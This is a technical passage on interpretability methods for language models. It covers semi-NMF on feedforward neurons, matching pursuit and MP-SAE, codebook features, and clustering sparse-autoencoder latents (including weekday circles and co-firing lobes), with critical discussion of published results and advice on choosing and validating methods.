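In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), Shafran, Geiger and Geva applied semi-NMF to the neurons in the feedforward blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They made the dictionary sparse instead of the codes. During training, they kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each feature (5% in GPT-2) and set the rest to zero. A feedforward block in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so each feature combines about 143 of them. This kind of sparsity makes sense for neurons because the non-linear function fixes their axes, but it would make little sense in the residual stream.

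Each feature can be interpreted from its row of *A* and its column of *D*. The row gives the feature's strength at every token in the data, so the largest entries show which passages it responds to. One feature in Llama responded to "resonates", "resonating" and "resonate", and another to phrases about implementing or establishing something, such as police enacting curfews. The column lists the feature's neurons. Multiplying it by the block's output weights gives the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream.

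The data set contained only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, ten for each of 20 concepts. The researchers extracted 100 to 400 features from them. To test whether the features generalised, they had the same model describe each feature and write five new sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. More than 75% of the features had a higher cosine similarity with the sentences that fitted than with those that didn't. This was about as good as public SAEs for the blocks' outputs, and better than SAEs with the same number of latents trained on the same 200 sentences.

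The steering test used the same prompt and scoring as the later test of mixtures of factor analyzers, with a maximum score of 2. Shafran and colleagues amplified one feature at a time, at seven strengths and with both signs, and GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs. They report that semi-NMF outperformed both kinds of SAE at every layer they tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means, which has the advantage of labelled examples.

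The scores were low, as they were for mixtures of factor analyzers. With 100 features in Llama, semi-NMF averaged 0.10 in the first layer, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last layer. In the later layers, the target concept was described by the words that the feature's vector directly promotes or suppresses. Pushing a model towards words that a vector already promotes is an easy test, but it was equally easy for the other methods.

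The comparison with small SAEs is also less informative than it seems. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them and had trouble finding good settings, because weak penalties gave dense codes and strong ones left many latents dead. SAEs may be poorly suited to a set of only 200 sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs on small-scale evaluations but reports that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. Nobody yet knows how semi-NMF would perform with the tens of thousands of features that SAEs routinely learn.

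Inference also takes more computation than with an SAE. Semi-NMF has no encoder, so finding the best non-negative coefficients for a new activation means solving a small optimisation problem. Shafran and colleagues avoided this in their tests by using cosine similarity with each feature, but the features weighted by these similarities don't add up to the activation.

### Factorising the features again

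Applying semi-NMF to its own dictionary can produce a hierarchy. The first factorisation gives $X \approx D_0A_0$, and a second with fewer features gives $D_0 \approx D_1A_1$, so $X \approx D_1A_1A_0$. The survey *Deep matrix factorizations* (2020) describes such methods as a way to find hierarchical features in a data set, and suggests making each level smaller than the one before. Shafran and colleagues used levels of 400, 200, 100 and 50 features and then adjusted all the levels together by gradient descent.

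In GPT-2 Small's activations on sentences about time, features for individual days merged into broader ones, such as a weekend feature that responded to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend", and eventually into one for days of the week. Unlike a dendrogram, repeated factorisation lets a feature have more than one parent, so a "Sunday" feature could contribute to both a weekend feature and a religious one.

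Shared neurons help to explain the merging. In one factorisation, the seven weekday features had a core set of neurons in common, and each day also had neurons of its own. When Shafran and colleagues amplified the core neurons in GPT-2 Large, the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) for all seven day names rose by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying only Wednesday's own neurons raised the logit for "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered the logit for every other day by at least 2.7. The separation was less clean for Saturday, whose neurons also raised "Sunday" by 0.7. Still, these results are direct evidence that the model combines a part common to all the days with a part specific to each, which a partition into seven clusters would hide.

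A broader test covered 93 parent features in Llama and 67 in Gemma. It measured what share of the tokens most promoted by the children were also among the parent's top 50. The share was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen features. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy belongs to the model and isn't an artefact of the method. However, the second factorisation rebuilds each child from a sum that includes its parent, so parents and children share a direction by design. A control that built parents from randomly grouped children would show how much of the overlap comes from this.

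### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit finds a sparse code for an activation when the dictionary is already known. It picks the dictionary vector that best matches the activation, subtracts that vector's contribution, and looks for the best match to what remains. With dictionary vectors of length 1, the steps are:

1. Set the residual *r* equal to the activation *x*.
2. Find the dictionary vector *v* with the largest dot product with *r*.
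3. Record $v\cdot r$ as its coefficient and replace *r* with $r-(v\cdot r)\,v$.
4. Return to step 2 until the residual is small enough or the code has as many latents as the user allows.

For the activation *a* + *b*, both dot products are 1, so the algorithm can start with either vector. If it picks *a*, the residual is *b*. The dot products are then 0 and 1, so it picks *b*, which leaves a residual of zero. The code is (1, 1). For 10*a* + 10*b* the code is (10, 10), so the coefficients measure strength.

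A TopK encoder that chose the two largest dot products would also get this right, but it can fail when dictionary vectors are similar. Suppose the dictionary also contains *a*′, which has a cosine of 0.95 with *a* and is perpendicular to *b*. For the activation *a* + 0.9*b*, the dot products with *a*, *a*′ and *b* are 1, 0.95 and 0.9, so TopK would choose *a* and *a*′ and miss *b*. Matching pursuit subtracts *a* first, which leaves 0.9*b*. The dot product with *a*′ is then zero, so it chooses *b* next.

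Matching pursuit can also fail, because it never revises a choice. Suppose a dictionary contains *a*, *b* and *c* = 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*. For the input *a* + *b*, the dot product with *c* is 1.4, so the algorithm picks *c* first. It then adds 0.16*b* and is left with −0.12*a*, which no dictionary vector matches with a positive coefficient. The reconstruction misses only 0.7% of the squared length, but the code contains *c* and a small amount of *b* instead of *a* and *b*. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant that recomputes all the coefficients after each choice, would reconstruct the input exactly as 1.25*c* + 0.25*b*, but it would still use *c* instead of *a*.

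### K-SVD

K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, learns the dictionary as well. It alternates between two steps:

1. With the dictionary fixed, find a code for each activation with at most a set number of non-zero coefficients, usually by orthogonal matching pursuit.
2. For each dictionary vector in turn, take only the activations that use it and subtract the contributions of all the other vectors. Then replace the vector with the direction that best fits these remainders, and update its coefficients at the same time.

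A singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the best direction, which gives the method its name. If each activation had only one active latent and every coefficient were fixed at 1, the best choice would instead be the mean of the activations assigned to that latent, and the algorithm would be k-means.

K-SVD takes a lot of computation because it solves a separate coding problem for every activation in every round. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, call this repeated coding a key bottleneck of dictionary learning. An SAE avoids it by training an encoder that computes each activation's code in a single pass.

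### Matching pursuit inside an autoencoder

Costa and colleagues combined the two approaches in MP-SAE, an autoencoder whose encoder runs a fixed number of matching pursuit steps. Gradient descent trains the dictionary through all the steps. The encoder and decoder use the same vectors, so MP-SAE has about half the parameters of an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents.

They compared it with four kinds of ordinary SAE on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With 1,000 latents, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better at every level of sparsity they tried. With ten active latents, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its early steps tended to choose latents that looked like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes. Its dictionary as a whole was more redundant than the other SAEs' dictionaries, but the latents it chose for any one image overlapped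 less, as the example with *a*′ suggests.

A companion paper by the same team, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), argues that matching pursuit suits hierarchies in which directions at different levels are perpendicular, while those at the same level may overlap. "Dog" and "cat" could then have similar directions, but both would be perpendicular to "animal". Given an activation that represents a dog, matching pursuit could pick "animal" first and subtract it, leaving only what distinguishes dogs from other animals. On artificial trees of this kind, MP-SAE was the only method tested that preserved both the overlap within levels and the separation between levels.

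*Shaped SAEs* (2026) cites work in which matching pursuit improved reconstruction of language model activations without reducing absorption, in which a specific latent incorporates the direction of a general one. It also did not improve sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict a known property. The absorption result is unexpected given the reasoning above about MP-SAE, but the example with *c* suggests a reason. If "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular directions of length 1, an activation equal to their sum has a dot product of 1.41 with a latent of length 1 that points the same way, but only 1 with "animal". Once the dictionary contains the combined latent, matching pursuit selects it first because it explains more of the activation in one step.

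Researchers also disagree about whether a model could use features that take several steps to find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a 2023 argument that a linear map and a simple non-linear function might be unable to use a code that requires an iterative solver. A feedforward block reads its input in roughly that way, so it may be unable to use a feature that appears only after several subtractions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* argues instead that useful features needn't be linearly accessible, citing meaningful features that MP-SAE found in a model of images and text. A model could perhaps do the subtractions over several layers. Removing such a feature and checking whether the output changes would give better evidence that the model uses it than finding the feature does.

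The clearest disadvantage of choosing latents one after another is that inference takes more computation. For activations with 2,304 dimensions and a dictionary of 16,384 vectors, one pass takes about 38 million multiplications, so choosing 64 latents takes 64 passes, or about 2.4 billion multiplications. Precomputing the dot products between all pairs of dictionary vectors would avoid most of this arithmetic, but it would require storing 268 million numbers, and the steps would still have to run in sequence. The advantage is that the user can decide after training how many latents to use. Each step reduces the squared error by the square of the new coefficient, so adding steps never makes the reconstruction worse.

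### Discrete codes

A codebook keeps the yes-or-no membership of k-means but lets an activation belong to several clusters at once. Tamkin and colleagues introduced codebook features in 2023 by inserting codebooks into a network's layers, so that each layer passed on only the sum of the few codebook vectors most similar to the original activation. They then trained the network further to work with these sums. Choosing eight codes from 10,000 takes about 91 bits, close to the 93 bits for a mixture of factor analyzers with 8,000 regions.

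The rest of the network receives only the codes, so there is no unexplained remainder that could contain other features. But the codes describe the retrained network, which may work differently from the original. They also don't record how strongly each feature is active, so *a* + *b* and 3*a* + *b* get the same code.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) returns to a single code per token. It trains a codebook of 400 vectors to predict a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's. For each token, the method adjusts the lower activation slightly and replaces it with the nearest codebook vector. A small transformer then predicts the higher activations from the sequence of codes. During training, the method picks at random among the five nearest vectors, favouring closer ones, which keeps more of the codebook in use.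 L0 is still 1, so the method is no better than k-means at representing several features at once. The transformer also receives the lower activations before quantisation, so it can predict well even if the codes leave out a lot.

Garg and colleagues compared the cross-layer codebook with LACOAT's hierarchical clusters, two types of SAE and a single-layer codebook, using four models and three classification tasks. They removed the direction of the most important token's concept from the sentence's activation and measured how well a classifier could still predict the label. The cross-layer codebook reduced the classifier's performance most in 5 of the 12 model-task combinations, hierarchical clustering in 3, the single-layer codebook in 2 and each type of SAE in 1. Compared with hierarchical clustering alone, the cross-layer codebook did better in 8 of the 12. Hierarchical clustering did better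 on all three tasks with Llama-2-7B, so the codebook's advantage may not carry over to larger models.

In a human study, 14 people saw word clouds for 19 film reviews and guessed whether the model had classified each review as positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with the codebook and 54% with hierarchical clusters, where random guessing would give 50%. The codebook did well partly because it sorts words by sentiment. In negative reviews, "entertainment" went to a code whose words were 91% from negative reviews, while in positive reviews it went to one whose words were 97% from positive reviews. This helps people guess sentiment, but the study doesn't show whether the codes are easier to interpret for other purposes.

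### Sorting reasoning steps with a very small autoencoder

An SAE with few latents can also resemble a clustering algorithm. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* used SAEs with between 5 and 50 latents for subspace clustering and trained them on activations averaged over each sentence of a model's written reasoning. The researchers assumed that one to three categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, characterise most sentences. A language model then named each latent after reading the 100 sentences that activated it most and 100 random sentences from the same category.

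The researchers chose the number of latents by scoring each set of categories on how reliably and confidently a language model could sort sentences into them, and on how distinct the categories were. The scores began to level off at 10 to 20 latents, and the final sets had 5 to 15. These small SAEs were also unusually stable across random seeds. Five training runs with 15 latents agreed on 93% of the latents on average, compared with about 30% for large SAEs. This stability is a practical advantage, but 15 latents can describe at most 15 dimensions of an activation that may have thousands, so they can't separate features in superposition.

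Whether such an SAE groups or decomposes activations depends on how people use its output. If a sentence has a strength of 3.0 for "checks a result" and 2.8 for "sets a subgoal", reading both strengths decomposes the activation into two parts. When the researchers later used the SAE to decide which kind of reasoning to encourage at a given token, they read only the strongest latent. That turns the SAE into a partition with one region for each latent. The sentence then counts only as a check, and its label doesn't show that the two strengths differed by only 0.2.

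Labeling each sentence by its strongest latent puts it in a single cluster again, but gives up the SAE's main advantage over k-means, which is that several latents can be active together. K-means with the same number of clusters would therefore be a natural baseline for these labels. If it sorted the sentences equally well, the other active latents would be useful only to someone who looks at more than the strongest one.

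## Clustering the latents of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with tens of thousands of latents is too large for anyone to read through, and describing an activation by its strongest latent alone ignores the other active latents. Clustering the latents helps with both problems. The SAE first breaks each activation into latents, and a clustering algorithm then groups the latents. Each latent belongs to one group, but an activation with 41 active latents can belong to up to 41 groups.

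The SAE's reconstruction also divides exactly between the groups. Group *G* contributes

$$\hat{x}_G = \sum_{i\in G} f_i(x)\,v_i,$$

and these contributions add up, with the constant *b*, to the full reconstruction. In the earlier example with ten colours, two languages and five grammatical roles, the 17 latents should ideally form three groups. The activation for a red French noun would then have a part in each.

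### Two kinds of similarity

Clustering latents requires a measure of how similar two of them are. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists four things to compare: decoder directions, firing patterns, effects on the model's output and written explanations. It warns that these comparisons can give conflicting results. Most clustering studies use directions or firing patterns. A latent fires when its strength is above zero, or above a small threshold.

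For directions, the usual measure is cosine similarity. For firing patterns, suppose latent *i* fires in $n_i$ of *T* passages, latent *j* in $n_j$, and both in $n_{ij}$. Two common measures are the Jaccard similarity and the phi coefficient:

$$J = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i+n_j-n_{ij}}, \qquad \phi = \frac{T n_{ij}-n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i(T-n_i)\,n_j(T-n_j)}}.$$

Jaccard similarity is the number of passages where both latents fire divided by the number where at least one fires. The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the two latents' binary firing patterns, so it is zero when they fire independently.

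Suppose one latent responds to mathematical markup and has direction (0.8, 0.6), while another responds to words such as "lemma" and has direction (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Out of 1,000 passages, the first fires in 40, the second in 50, and both in 30. Their Jaccard similarity is 30/60 = 0.5, and their phi coefficient is 28,000/42,708, or about 0.66. The table compares this pair with two others that fire equally often.

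| Pair of latents | Cosine | Passages with both | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup and "lemma" | 0 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Two unrelated latents | 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Similar directions, never together | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

Cosine similarity can't distinguish the first pair from the second, and the firing measures barely distinguish the second from the third. Rare latents that fire independently seldom fire together, so they look almost the same as latents that never do.

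The colour example is even harder to cluster. All 17 directions are perpendicular, so every cosine is zero. Phi is −0.11 between two colours, −0.25 between two roles, −1 between the languages, and zero between latents from different families. Latents in the same family therefore exclude one another, and an algorithm that looks for high similarity would miss all three families.

### HDBSCAN and the points it leaves out

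K-means has to put every latent somewhere, even one that resembles no other. HDBSCAN, a density-based method, looks for crowded regions and leaves the remaining points unassigned. It works as follows:

1. For each point, find the distance to its *m*-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance. It is small where points are crowded.
2. Replace the distance between two points by the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. This moves isolated points farther from everything else.
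3. Build a single-linkage tree from the new distances.
4. Follow the tree down from the top. If a branch splits and both sides have at least the minimum cluster size, count them as two new clusters. If one side is too small, its points drop out and the other side continues as the same cluster.
5. Score each cluster by how long its points stay in it, measured in units of 1/distance. Keep the non-overlapping clusters with the highest total score.

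For example, HDBSCAN can be run on points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30, with *m* = 2 and a minimum cluster size of three. The point at 30 has a core distance of 19, so it drops out at that distance. The other six points split into two groups of three at a distance of 8, and both groups stay intact until the distance falls to 2. Each group scores 3 × (1/2 − 1/8) = 1.125. Their combined score of 2.25 is higher than the undivided cluster's score of about 0.8, so HDBSCAN returns the two groups and leaves 30 unassigned. K-means with two clusters would put 30 in a cluster of its own, because that gives a *W* of 154, compared with 275 if 30 is grouped with 10, 11 and 12.

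People often project the data to two dimensions with UMAP before running HDBSCAN. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points on a plane so that linked ones stay close. This rescales the distances around each point, which evens out the differences in density that HDBSCAN depends on. It can also split a continuous cloud of points into separate groups, which HDBSCAN would then report as clusters. It is safer to cluster the original directions and use UMAP only to draw the result.

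### Grouping decoder directions in GPT-2 and Gemma

One team ran HDBSCAN in that order on public SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, using cosine similarity between decoder directions and, in some runs, a minimum cluster size of three. Most latents were left unassigned. In GPT-2, the best layer had about 35% of its latents in clusters. In Gemma, more than 90% were unassigned at every layer.

Some of the groups are easy to recognise. One in GPT-2's first layer contains 17 latents for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern". Another has five latents for different uses of the word "side", and a third has latents for days of the week plus one for "Yesterday". But these are selected examples, and the team did not report what share of all clusters made sense. They also tried k-means and agglomerative clustering, with mixed results, but gave no figures for comparing the methods.

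The unassigned latents may have no close neighbours. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour. The similarities were well above those for random directions, but few latents had extremely similar neighbours. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97, and those that were active were not typical latents. In the image model Inception-v1, however, a meaningful fraction of latents were very similar.

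### Days of the week on a circle

The weekday group had a precedent in the work of Engels and colleagues, who clustered decoder directions to find features with more than one dimension. They argue that a large SAE spreads a circle over many latents because a few latents spanning its plane would have to be active together, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Neighbouring latents then have similar directions, so clustering can recover the circle.

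For GPT-2, they applied spectral clustering to about 25,000 latents from layer 7 and set the number of clusters to 1,000. Spectral clustering treats the similarities between latents as link strengths in a network. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from those links to place strongly linked latents close together, then typically runs k-means on the new positions.

This was hard to run on the 65,536 latents of their Mistral 7B SAE, so they used a simpler method. They linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set of latents as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters.

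Single linkage can join dissimilar latents through a chain of similar ones, which is useful when the latents lie around a circle. If seven latents are evenly spaced around a flat circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, and latents on nearly opposite sides have a cosine of −0.90. A cosine threshold between 0.31 and 0.62 links the neighbours, which puts all seven latents in one cluster. With only five latents, the neighbours' cosine would be 0.31, and the same threshold would separate them. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues could recover the weekday cluster at a range of intermediate thresholds. Low thresholds merged everything, and high ones separated every latent.

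Next, they computed each cluster's contribution to the activations, skipped activations where none of its latents fired, and ran PCA on the remaining contributions. In GPT-2, days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century appeared in order around circles. Days and months did so in Mistral too, with "winter" between December and January. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first measured intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also found that the circle of months undulates in a third dimension.

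Engels and colleagues scored how irreducible each cluster's points were, using two measures. The separability index is the smallest mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between two perpendicular coordinates, over all rotations of the plane. It is low if the points split into independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points within a narrow band around any line, and it is high if one part is often absent. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. When the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters were ranked by a combination of the two, the clusters for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. The ranking helps in choosing which clusters to inspect, but a high rank doesn't guarantee that a person can interpret the cluster.

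They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. In early layers, they moved the activation to another day's position on a circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. That circle came from labelled prompts, but a circle fitted within the plane found by clustering worked nearly as well. In layer 8, the circle from clustering left the new answer's logit 2.01 above the old one's, compared with 2.58 for the circle from labelled prompts. When they reused both layer-8 circles in layer 6, only the circle from clustering kept its effect.

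GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing. Finding a circle therefore doesn't show that the model calculates with it. Such circles are also uncommon among the clusters. Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral, and found no other obviously interesting and irreducible features in Mistral.

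*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looked for the same redundancy across many clusters. It clustered decoder directions from the GPT-2 and Mistral SAEs and counted how many principal components captured 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 2.18 latents per component in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. However, even perpendicular directions would give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, because the count leaves out a fifth of the variance. The measure therefore accounts for part of the excess above 1 in both models, and for a larger share of it in Mistral.

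Another option is to look for planes directly. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used *k*-subspace clustering, which replaces each k-means centroid with a low-dimensional subspace. Opposite points on a circle lie in the same plane, so they can be grouped without a chain of neighbours between them.

### Latents that fire in the same documents

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped latents by when they fire and then checked whether latents in the same group also had similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ran 50,000 documents through the model. They counted two latents as firing together if both had a strength above 1 somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" could easily count as firing together under this rule, even though they rarely fire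 on the same token.

Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to the phi coefficients and call the resulting groups lobes. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe mostly split into a lobe for short messages and dialogue and a lobe for scientific papers.

To test the link with directions, they also clustered the latents by cosine and measured how well the two sets of labels agreed, after correcting for chance. They then trained a logistic regression to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above a control with shuffled cosine labels, and the regression's result was 74 standard deviations above a control with random directions. Of the five firing measures they tried, phi gave the closest match with the directions, but clustering with the other four, including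 Jaccard, also produced the code and mathematics lobe.

The link between firing and direction is clearly not due to chance, but these figures don't measure its strength, because with 16,000 latents even a weak link could be many standard deviations from chance. The lobes are also very broad, so a lobe for code and mathematics is more useful for an overview of the SAE than for explaining any one activation.

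Li and colleagues also ran k-means on the differences between pairs of latents. If one direction turns countries into capitals, the difference between Austria and Vienna should resemble the one between Switzerland and Bern. Their first search found mostly noise. When they studied the model's activations for known word pairs, they found that differences in word length hid the pattern. Removing such irrelevant differences made the clusters much tighter but used the labels of the word pairs. Comparing centroid differences, as suggested earlier for happiness, could run into the same problem.

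### Choosing between directions and firing

The warning by Bhalla and colleagues that similar directions are a poor guide to grouping came from a comparison of five measures. It used nine latents from Llama-3.1-8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. A good measure would give high values within each set and low values between sets. The correlation of strengths failed along with cosine similarity. The best were the probability that one latent fires given that another does, and the couplings of an Ising model. This model comes from physics and gives a firing pattern the probability

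$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if latent *i* fires and −1 otherwise. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires overall. A positive coupling $J_{ij}$ means that two latents tend to fire together, and a negative one means that they exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Grouping latents by the size of their couplings, whatever the sign, could find families like the colours in the worked example, which a search for high phi would miss.

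Cosine similarity's failure on weekdays seems to contradict the circles that Engels and colleagues found with it. The small number of latents may explain this. Three latents on different sides of a circle may have low or negative cosine similarities, and the test lacks the latents between them that would connect them. A test with only nine latents is weak evidence that one measure is better in general. On a full SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one for uncertainty in scientific measurements that the researchers had not looked for.

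### Maps of concepts and units of a circuit

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool that lets people browse an SAE's latents from a broad overview down to finer detail. Marcílio-Jr and Eler had GPT5-mini write a short explanation of each of 36,864 latents from the small model SmolLM2, based on the 16 passages that activated it most. They then converted the explanations into vectors and arranged them with HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP. The top level shows a few representative latents, and selecting one opens the latents around it. For example, one representative for symbols and markers opened into 20 latents, including separate groups for programming tokens and list separators.

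The map makes it easier to find rare latents, such as one for dashes and list markers inside a larger punctuation group. But it positions latents by their explanations, so a vague or wrong explanation puts a latent in the wrong place. Two latents with similar explanations may also affect the model differently. Marcílio-Jr and Eler present a case study and don't measure whether people find concepts faster with the tool.

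Grouping latents also simplifies circuits, which are graphs of the latents that influence one another and the model's answer to a prompt. A circuit can contain hundreds of latents from different layers, so researchers merge similar ones into "supernodes", often by hand. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) automate this step in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They argue that decoder directions from different layers are hard to compare because each SAE learned to reconstruct a different set of activations. Instead, they describe each latent by the tokens where it fires most strongly, weighted by how strongly it fires, and represent each token by its concatenated activations from all layers.

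The distance between two latents is then the smallest average distance that the weight on one set of points must move to match the other set. If one latent fires equally at positions 0 and 2 on a line, and another at 1 and 3, every point has to move by 1, so the distance is 1. This measure uses all the selected contexts, and two latents can count as similar without firing on the same tokens.

In a test of the supernodes, a language model described half of a supernode's latents and then tried to pick out another member from a mixed set. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, averaged over 200 circuits.

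| Distance between latents | Gemma-2-2B, 50 latents | GPT-2, 50 latents | Gemma-2-2B, 200 latents | GPT-2, 200 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport cost | 60.5 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 73.7 |
| Cosine of decoder directions | 51.9 | 69.0 | 55.2 | 71.8 |
| Straight-line distance between directions | 54.9 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 72.0 |

The transport cost clearly beats cosine on Gemma, but the two are nearly equal on GPT-2. Cao and colleagues also looked for latents that repeatedly shared a supernode across circuits for similar tasks. In circuits that continue a numbered sequence, one such group detected opening brackets and another detected the repeated pattern.

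Clustering can also use effects on the model. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* took 150 concepts from SAE latents of Gemma-2-9B and, for each one, found 256 neurons that steer the model towards it. Clustering the concepts by the Jaccard similarity of their neuron sets gave 26 mostly coherent groups and left 15 concepts unassigned. The groups must depend on fairly small differences in overlap, since 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. Two sets that shared only those 81 neurons would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.19.

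### Errors the clusters inherit

Clustering can't recover the right features if the SAE has learned the wrong latents, and it may hide the problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that an L0 above or below the true value mixed correlated features into the same latents. The average similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the correct L0. The latents of a badly tuned SAE could therefore seem to form tighter clusters because they contain pieces of the same features.

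Absorption can cause the opposite problem by separating latents that belong together. In the earlier case of "short", the latent that fired pointed only slightly along the "starts with S" direction, and the main "starts with S" latent didn't fire at all. Clustering by cosine similarity or by firing on the same token would probably not group the two, although both carry the same information about spelling.

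Even with a good SAE, a group of latents may be a family of features rather than a single feature. If feature splitting has divided a broad latent, the group may restore it. But latents can also be similar because they share a topic, as in the code and mathematics lobe. Interventions on the weekday circle are evidence that Mistral uses the days' positions together. Nobody has run a similar test on the 17 latents for compass directions in GPT-2, so they could belong to one feature with a position for each direction, or to several features that appear in similar contexts.

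## Choosing a method and checking its clusters

Interventions like the one on Mistral's weekday circle are the strongest test of a group, but each takes work to set up, so it helps to weed out bad groups first. A sensible order is to pick a method that suits the question, choose its settings, and check whether a second run finds the same clusters. The next steps are comparisons with random data and random networks, then blind reading, and finally interventions on the model.

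### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Start with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Which passages resemble this one inside the model? | Leader clustering, since each cluster has an observed activation and its passage | Clusters depend on the order of the data |
| What kinds of activation are there? | Repeated k-means splits, or Ward's method on a sample | Each activation has only one path |
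| Does this text contain a certain concept? | A classifier or difference-in-means if there are labels, otherwise centroids | One concept may occupy several clusters |
| What would steer the output towards a concept? | A prompt or difference-in-means for a known concept, a mixture of factor analyzers to find unknown ones | Text may become less fluent |
| Which features does this activation contain? | A sparse autoencoder (SAE), with its latents grouped afterwards | Latents vary between runs and can absorb one another |

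For detection, having labels matters more than the choice of clustering method. Rumbelow tested regions on 500 concepts from AxBench, using 144 labelled texts per concept to choose a region and 72 others to test it. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. The best set of regions averaged 0.937, below two methods that learn from labels, difference-in-means (0.946) and ReFT-r1 (0.965). Building the detector directly is therefore the better choice when a list of concepts and labelled texts is available, and clusters are more useful when there is no such list.

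A code with one active region is poorly suited to editing a single attribute of an activation. On RAVEL, Rumbelow's 203 regions scored at most 0.06 for changing the intended attribute and about 0.5 for leaving the others unchanged. Finer regions might score better, but they would still mix attributes.

The choice of method also depends on whether every activation needs a label. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared clustering methods on sentences from the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. HDBSCAN gave better-separated clusters but left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned. Following the reasoning from sentence to sentence required a label for each one, so the study used k-means, which assigns every sentence to a cluster. Leaving that many sentences unassigned might be acceptable for browsing.

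### Choosing *K*, a threshold or a rank

The simplest way to choose *K* is to start small and keep doubling it, for example from 250 to 16,000, fitting the clusters on some documents and evaluating them on others at each size. Splitting by document matters because nearby tokens often have similar activations, so a random split of tokens would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.

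For a mixture, the held-out log-likelihood is the average of log *p*(*x*) over the second set of documents. If it rises and then falls as *K* grows, the larger models are overfitting, and the remedy is fewer components, a simpler covariance or more data. The rank of a mixture of factor analyzers also needs a sweep, preferably with the same total number of stored vectors at each rank. For example, 1,000 regions with a mean and ten loadings each store 11,000 vectors, as do 5,500 regions with a mean and one loading each. Comparing these two models on held-out text shows whether extra vectors help more as directions within regions or as new regions.

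K-means has no likelihood, and its held-out explained variance usually keeps rising as clusters are added, so the number of clusters has to be chosen by performance on the task. In Rumbelow's detection test, AUROC rose from 0.889 with 226 regions to 0.937 with 5,796, then fell to 0.930 with 18,674. But when a classifier used all the regions at once to predict properties of a text, its accuracy was still improving at 20,295 regions. With 203 regions, it reached 82% of the accuracy of a classifier on raw activations, and with 20,295 it reached 90.5%.

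Leader clustering needs a distance threshold instead of *K*. Rumbelow sets it at a chosen percentile of the distances between sampled activations, which makes thresholds comparable across layers. The number of regions still varies with the text. At the same percentile in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the method found 42 regions for programming problems and 89 for chat.

Rumbelow's method stops adding regions when a batch of 16,384 activations produces no new one. This rule can miss rare kinds of activation. If a kind occurs once per 100,000 tokens on average, and occurrences are independent, a batch that size has an 85% chance of containing no examples of it.

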